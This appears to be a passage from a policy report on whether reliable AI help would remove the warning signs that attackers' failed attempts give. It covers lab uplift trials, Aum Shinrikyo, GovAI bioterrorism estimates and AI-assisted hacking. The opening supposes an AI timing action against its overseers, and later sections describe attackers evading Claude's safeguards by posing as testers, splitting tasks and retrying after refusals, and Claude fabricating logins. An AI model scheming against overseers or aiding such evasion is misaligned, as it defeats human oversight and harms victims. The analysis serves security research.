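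The argument changes somewhat if the AI chooses when to act against its overseers. *Preparing for a warning shot* describes an older view, which it associates with the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, that by the time evidence of such behaviour appears, it is too late to respond. One reply is that developers now retrain and replace models often. A model that expects to be replaced before it could succeed might make a clumsy attempt early, which overseers could notice. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* nevertheless expects fewer warnings as systems get better at strategy, whether or not they have become safer, because a system that could safely wait would have reason to act only once it was likely to succeed.

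## Laboratory trials where people need trial and error

Biology is the usual example of work that takes people many failed attempts to get right. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as routine in the laboratory. An AI that could get a novice through such work on the first attempt would prevent many failures. Researchers have begun to measure this kind of help with uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

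### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and to Michael Polanyi. Hayek argued in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local knowledge they often cannot fully express. Polanyi argued in 1966 that science depends on both explicit methods and the practices and standards that scientists pick up from one another.

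Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, explains why biology takes so much trial and error. Pipetting, or moving small, exact amounts of liquid, is the most basic laboratory skill, yet students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Many biological materials are fragile, small errors in concentration can ruin a result, and a stray microbe can multiply until it takes over a sample. Biologists mostly learn to avoid these problems from a mentor. Someone working alone may see an experiment fail and not find out why for weeks, if ever.

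### Ten novices with two attempts each

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of laboratory work. Their harmless task was to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more. Five people, chosen at random, had ChatGPT (running OpenAI's o1 model) and the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

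| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test found proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group's lead shrank from two people to one after the second attempt, as one would expect if the AI mainly helped people avoid a failed attempt. But with groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a first-attempt lead of at least two people about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so novices working alone would probably have done worse.

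Seven people finished, but the final test found proinsulin in only five of their samples. One of the other two had used ChatGPT and passed every daily check on the first attempt. The daily checks mostly looked for bacterial growth, which can occur even if the bacteria don't make the protein. If first-try success requires making the protein, 2 of 5 people succeeded with AI and 1 of 5 without.

In an earlier version of the study, participants used ChatGPT with vision and voice. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

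### Eight weeks of unlimited attempts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial run by the research organisation Active Site. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and attempt each task as often as they liked. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous biology requests, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than usual.

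The five tasks used harmless materials to represent the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to request. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

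| Task | Completed, with AI | Completed, internet only | Median attempts to succeed, with AI | Median attempts to succeed, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 5 | 8 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 3 | 4 |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 2 | 2 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | – | – |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates, with AI to without, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

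AI help made people faster at some tasks. The median time to succeed at cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 days without it, and the median for pipetting was two days with AI and three without. People with AI also got further on average. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the last four tasks.

The evidence on eventual success is weaker. The AI group's lead in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. The team did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this result could be due to chance. A later analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

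The published results do not include a first-attempt success rate. The attempt counts are only a rough substitute, because staff scored each submitted sample and some tasks required more than one. For example, even someone who did everything right in cell culture had to submit three samples in a row. The counts for pipetting are easier to interpret, because one set of samples could pass. Half of the people who succeeded at this basic skill with AI needed at least five attempts.

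The trial was also too small, given how few people completed the core tasks. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

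Success was concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at virus production, about four people would have completed all three core tasks, but nine did. People who did better on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture. This matters for security because an attacker might be one of the few capable novices, and AI's average effect is a poor guide to how much it would help that person.

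### Better answers without better results

Novices do much better with AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets the experts had attempted.

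In Zhang's study, a model working alone often beat a novice working with a model, so the novices were failing to get or use its best answers. METR (2026) notes that o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A developer judging from such scores alone would have expected far more than a 5% completion rate.

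Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups named YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

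If tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, a novice helped by an AI that knows every textbook still needs years of practice. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued in 2025 that safety assessments should stop assuming the barrier is strong. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they argue that so-called tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, many of which a model could explain in words. Brent and McKelvey point to a bomb-maker without scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources, fixing problems as they came up, which they consider harder than the laboratory techniques for handling animal viruses. They also think that models from late 2024 could already give meaningful help, and that existing benchmarks understate the risk.

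In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on their own bench experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If so, it is irrelevant that some techniques take years to master.

Olvera disagrees, arguing that each step of a biological project requires dozens of small judgements that a written protocol can't supply, because the right action depends on the material, the equipment and even the weather. She accepts that robots and live video feedback could eventually replace much of this skill, but says current automated systems need experts to set them up for each new workflow. A reader who had worked with DNA commented that her essay slightly exaggerates, since basic coordination and knowing how to use a pipette are enough for most solutions.

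Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks and traced many failures in the DNA task to its first step, choosing which pieces to use and how to join them. People could do this step entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several sets and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 finished, hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle, and the result had at first seemed to favour Olvera.

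| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Thirty-one of the 60 people who requested materials were following a plan that could not have worked. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. The other 31 may have succeeded less often even with a workable plan, since people who spot a bad plan may also be better at laboratory work. If they had succeeded at the same rate, good advice would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25.

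Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though nobody can tell how much from the old transcripts.

The other tasks gave mixed results. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. This is evidence against the view that such skills require an apprenticeship. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable DNA plan still failed, after weeks in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. The participants also never had to join the stages into one project. These results suggest that the need for hands-on skill delays novices and stops many of them, but that some persistent people overcome it, and that part of what looked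 like a lack of skill was bad advice.

### When a model chooses the experiments

A model can also direct the work while trained people or robots do the physical part. Lack of manual skill then mostly stops being a problem, but the model still has to work out what to try.

In one such project, OpenAI worked with the company Red Queen Bio to improve a standard, benign method for joining pieces of DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists ran the experiments and returned the results, and the model used them to propose more. After several rounds of trial and error, each of which took scientists' time, the method was 79 times as efficient.

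Current models aren't consistently good at choosing the next experiment. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) collected 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave AI agents the information available at the time and marked the agents' choices against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

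The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their choices, so they often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. Each agent made only one attempt at each decision, so the scores don't measure whether one of several proposals would have been right. The researchers also reworked tasks that a model had passed too easily, and there may have been good options besides the laboratory's actual decision. Both factors probably make the agents look worse than they would in ordinary work. Still, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

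### Twenty designs are not one try

The most impressive claims of first-round success in biology come from protein design. An antibody is a protein that attaches to a particular target, and researchers have traditionally found useful ones by immunising animals or screening huge collections of candidates. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery described tests of Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies from scratch. The team tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets, all in a single round. About 16% of the designs attached to their targets, and half of the targets had at least one design that attached.

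The company says this is more than a hundred times the success rate of earlier computational methods, which implies that the earlier rate was below about 0.16%. At a rate of 0.16%, a team would need almost 1,900 independent designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Twenty designs would give it about a 3% chance.

This is a large improvement, but "first round" does not mean "first try". The 16% is equivalent to pass@1, and the 50% is roughly pass@20. If every design had an independent 16% chance of success, 20 designs would include at least one success 97% of the time. Only half of the targets had a successful design, so some targets must have been much harder than others, or the designs for a target tended to fail together.

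Most of the designs still failed, but the failures added little delay because the designs were tested in parallel, in a process that took less than two weeks from design to result. An outsider who might have noticed months of repeated orders under the older methods would see a single small batch. Attaching to a target is only an early requirement for a medicine, so there would be more failures at later stages.

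### Why retries are worth less in the laboratory

A hacking agent often gets feedback within seconds, whereas a laboratory attempt can take days or weeks. The table compares how many attempts would fit into the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. The first row uses GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, with the agent running around the clock. The second uses the three-day Los Alamos task, with five working days a week. The success rates are invented, and the attempts are independent and run one after another.

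| Time per attempt | Attempts in eight weeks | Chance of any success at 5% per attempt | Chance of any success at 20% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4 hours | 87 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Three working days | 13 | 49% | 95% |
| Four weeks | 2 | 10% | 36% |

Raising the success rate per attempt from 5% to 20% barely helps a persistent hacker, who would succeed anyway, but it more than triples the chance of success for someone with time for only two attempts. The single-attempt success rate is therefore more useful for judging slow laboratory work than hacking that an attacker can repeat freely, and pass@k with a large k is less useful for judging laboratory work.

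People learn from failures, so later attempts should go better than assumed in the table. But people learn less when they can't tell what went wrong. Extra computing may not help much either, as with the medical conversations in HealthBench.

Feedback was unusually easy to get in the Active Site trial. Staff tested samples, and an outside company sequenced participants' DNA samples and returned the results within 24 hours. Someone working in secret would have to buy testing equipment, go without tests, or send samples to a company that might ask questions. The trial also supplied materials on request, whereas someone outside it who ordered the wrong ones would have to order and pay again.

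An attacker's persistence also matters. As a rule of thumb for sizing an uplift trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the number of people with AI should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the rule gives 100 people. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts before giving up if none succeeded. At three days each, those attempts would take 300 days, which is a long time to keep a laboratory hidden and funded.

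Some parts of laboratory work give fast feedback. A computer can check in seconds whether two pieces of DNA should fit together, so an AI agent could try and reject many bad plans before anyone started lab work. In the Active Site trial, people discovered bad plans at the bench, if at all. With better models, people would correct many of those plans on a computer instead, where a supplier would never see the failures and the company running the model would see them only if it was looking.

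## What failed attempts revealed in real attacks

The argument about warning signals depends on other people noticing an attacker's failures, understanding them and acting in time. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, is evidence against this assumption. The cult failed repeatedly over several years, and neighbours and police noticed some of what it was doing, but nobody stopped it.

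### Aum Shinrikyo

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet discovered outside a state. GovAI estimates that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The cult tried several times to spread biological agents but, as far as anyone knows, made nobody ill.

In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues describe the difficulties behind these failures. Their main sources were insiders, including imprisoned members they interviewed over three years. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought a lack of practical skill was part of the problem. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought people with the right training could make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

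The failures did not discourage the cult, according to Bleek. It also failed in several assassination attempts before it carried out deadly chemical attacks.

Some of the failures were noticeable. In the summer of 1993, cult members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building the cult owned in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Residents complained about a foul smell, but neither they nor the officials who responded knew it came from a biological attack. The officials took samples outside, but the cult refused to let them in. Nobody tested the samples for anthrax until years after the subway attack, when scientists found a strain used in animal vaccines.

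In June 1994, the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto. Eight people died, one of them after 14 years in a coma. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) reports no sign that the first responders recognised a nerve agent. Doctors worked out the general type of poison from blood tests, and a police laboratory identified sarin six days after the attack. The police initially focused on a local man who kept pesticides at home and whose wife was among the victims.

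The next month, people living near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes. In November, police found traces of sarin in the soil there, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police planned to raid the cult on 22 March. The cult was expecting a raid and attacked the subway on 20 March. The attack killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to a newspaper column that Lawfare quotes.

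The delay occurred because making sarin was not yet a crime in Japan, the law strongly protected religious organisations, and local police forces were investigating different crimes by the cult with little coordination. David Ignatius, who wrote the column, thought the case showed "how lax police can be".

For years, the cult tried to cause mass deaths with biological weapons and failed. Those failures protected people, even though the authorities did not act on the warnings they provided. A reliable AI might have removed that protection by helping the cult succeed on its first attempt, which in this case would have mattered much more than the loss of the warnings.

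### A plot exposed by a purchase

In June 2018, German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin in his flat and planned to use it in a bomb. A foreign intelligence service had noticed him ordering a large quantity of the raw material online and alerted the German authorities. In 2020, a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

A purchase he made in preparation for an attack alerted the authorities. He had already made some ricin, so they did not need to see him fail. Even with AI advice, he would still have had to buy the material, although someone who makes fewer mistakes might order less of it.

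Failures do sometimes expose a plot. In January 1995, a chemical fire in a Manila flat led police to plans to bomb about a dozen US airliners. The plotters had tested a small bomb on a passenger flight the month before, killing one man, but the test did not reveal the larger plan.

Authorities can also discover illegal work while looking into something else. GovAI mentions an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, which officials found because of a breach of building regulations. They hadn't known it was a biology laboratory.

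### How GovAI estimates success from past cases

GovAI's study of AI and bioterrorism estimates how often an individual, or a group of up to five, might start an epidemic with an engineered virus. No terrorist is known to have done this, so the study relies on comparisons, interviews and a survey of experts and forecasters. It separates technical success, which is making the virus in a working laboratory, from operational success, which includes getting the materials and avoiding the police.

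For operational success, the study looks at how often people have succeeded at other difficult crimes.

| Past cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists trying to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| Individuals among them who sought biological agents | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Terrorists interested in biological weapons in the 20th century | 8 of 14 | 57% |
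| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Sophisticated, high-value robberies | 18 of 23 | 78% |

GovAI treats the success rate of the assassination attempts as a lower limit, because presidents have unusually good protection, and that of the robberies as an upper limit, because the robbers had more resources and the sample probably overrepresents successes. From these and other comparisons, it estimates that novices in general succeed about 20% of the time.

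It then raises the estimate, since anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be more capable than the average novice. The size of this adjustment is unclear because the text gives the new rate as 50%, a detailed table gives 26% and the summary gives about 33%. The summary also labels its figures as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, although they closely match the success rates elsewhere in the study. Taken literally, the label would mean that experts get caught more often than novices.

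The estimated chance of technical success depends heavily on how long an attacker persists. For someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the survey's median estimate was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. But GovAI expects most attackers to give up long before then. It estimates that 32% of those who put in one month would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. It based these figures on bomb plots, biological crimes and the survey, and used data on how long people keep up diets and gym memberships as a rough check.

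Combining the two sets of figures gives an overall success rate of about 1%, which is also GovAI's estimate. If AI let novices achieve in three months what currently takes twelve, about 32% of them, rather than 8%, would stay long enough to have a 7% chance of success. The overall rate would then more than double, to at least 2.2%, just because fewer people would give up before reaching that point.

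GovAI models detection much more simply in its study. It rates avoiding the police as low to medium difficulty and includes it in a single operational success rate, which does not depend on how many times an attacker fails or how long the work takes. In the summary, that rate is also the same with and without AI, even though the AI scenario includes help with avoiding detection.

GovAI estimates that AI could raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Most of this increase comes from more people succeeding in the laboratory, and none comes from authorities getting less warning. If fewer failures also made attackers harder to catch, the risk would be higher than the study's estimate. The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so omitting this effect may not be the largest source of error.

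Other evidence in the study suggests that authorities can catch attackers in ways other than noticing failed attempts. In one set of cases, 26% of lone attackers revealed specific intentions beforehand, and in another, 76% leaked information of some kind. But warning signs can exist for years before an arrest. Lone attackers stayed free for an average of 1,900 days between their first known preparation and their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups.

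### An AI-assisted spying campaign in 2025

Records of computer attacks show more directly how attackers use AI. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

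The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four, the group succeeded against about 13% of its targets. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts per target, so its report cannot be used to calculate a first-try success rate.

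Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check every result. Checking a login takes little effort, but when an attacker tries a false one on a live network, the defenders might see the failed attempt.

Anthropic reports that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At the attack's peak, the group was making thousands of requests, at several operations per second. It had avoided detection until then by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

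So the warning came from the volume of activity on the AI company's own system and did not require any intrusion to fail. Much of that activity would have happened even if every intrusion had succeeded. In one case, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a victim's data after getting in. Detection still came too late for the organisations the group had already entered.

The targets could also have noticed the attempts themselves. If 26 of the 30 attempted intrusions failed and each of those targets had a 10% chance of recognising the attempt, there was a 94% chance that at least one would. That would have helped the other targets only if the target that noticed had shared what it saw quickly enough.

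### The rise in attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers combined software originally made for security testers with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The effects ranged from outages to full control of a victim's systems.

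The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses was new, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the tools search a target exhaustively and learn from their failures instantly. This makes them noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth".

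These attackers seem to rely mostly on many tries. Their tools try to exploit each of a target's internet-connected systems in quick succession, and most attempts presumably fail. An attacker who can easily make many attempts has little need for a reliable model. An attacker with a 10% chance of success against each of 30 similar targets would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

Attackers also retry when a model refuses to help. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that in the worst case attackers can start a new session and "try, try again". When the model runs on the attacker's own computer, no company sees those refusals.

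Some individual attacks are closer to first-try success. Johnson reports that one attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands to a database through an application that uses it. Johnson doesn't report how many failed attempts the agent made first. A single successful run can contain many errors, as on AISI's simulated networks. Any errors here would have occurred on a live system, but the defenders would have had only those 90 minutes to notice them.

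Analysts whom Johnson interviewed say attackers are also increasingly building new software for each victim. Security companies have traditionally recognised attackers by their tools, so an attack on one victim could help protect the next. That protection weakens if the next victim faces different software, even if the attackers fail as often as before.

Attackers may not rely on many tries for much longer. Most of the attacks the NCSC described used cheap, easy-to-get models, whereas the models that solved Zero Energy every time were among the best available. If criminals get models that reliable, the failed attempts that now give them away could quickly become less common. The NCSC published a further warning on 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

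### What the records leave out

These cases are not a fair sample of attacks, because people can write only about attacks that someone discovered. Suppose 500 attackers are noisy and 500 are quiet, and defenders detect 60% of the noisy ones and 5% of the quiet ones. The records would contain 300 noisy attackers and 25 quiet ones. A researcher would find that 92% of known attackers were noisy and might conclude that attackers usually give themselves away, although half of them rarely do.

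The NCSC's observation that AI-assisted attacks are easy to detect has this problem, as does Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they coordinated AI agents than for their technical skill. That may be true of the users it caught, but the ones it missed could be different.

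Terrorism records have a different bias. GovAI expects the databases to include too many successes relative to attempts, because a bombing is hard to miss but a plotter who tries something at home, fails and gives up may leave no record. It found only about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some experts it interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin there, which is over 30 times the public rate.

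Some of the missing cases in this gap may be plots that the police stopped and never publicised, rather than failures that went unnoticed. US law does not require local police to report every ideologically motivated crime they prevent. In other cases, people may have given up before making a real attempt. The public record does not distinguish between these cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a failure leads to discovery.

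Even our knowledge of Aum Shinrikyo's failures depends on the cult's later success. Researchers learned about many of its failures with biological weapons from members imprisoned after the subway attack. If the cult had given up in 1993, the smell in Kameido might still be known only as a neighbourhood complaint.

Records also take time to appear. On 3 November 2026, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The two statements may refer to different kinds of attack, but anyone who had read only Martin's report would have thought the danger was still to come.

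Exercises in which someone knows the full number of attempts would give a better estimate. A company could hire testers to attack its network, have them log every failure, and count how many its security team noticed. This would directly measure the detection rate d from the simple model, at least for attackers who behave like the testers. GovAI suggests similar real-world tests of the checks on DNA orders, which could show how many suspicious orders get through.
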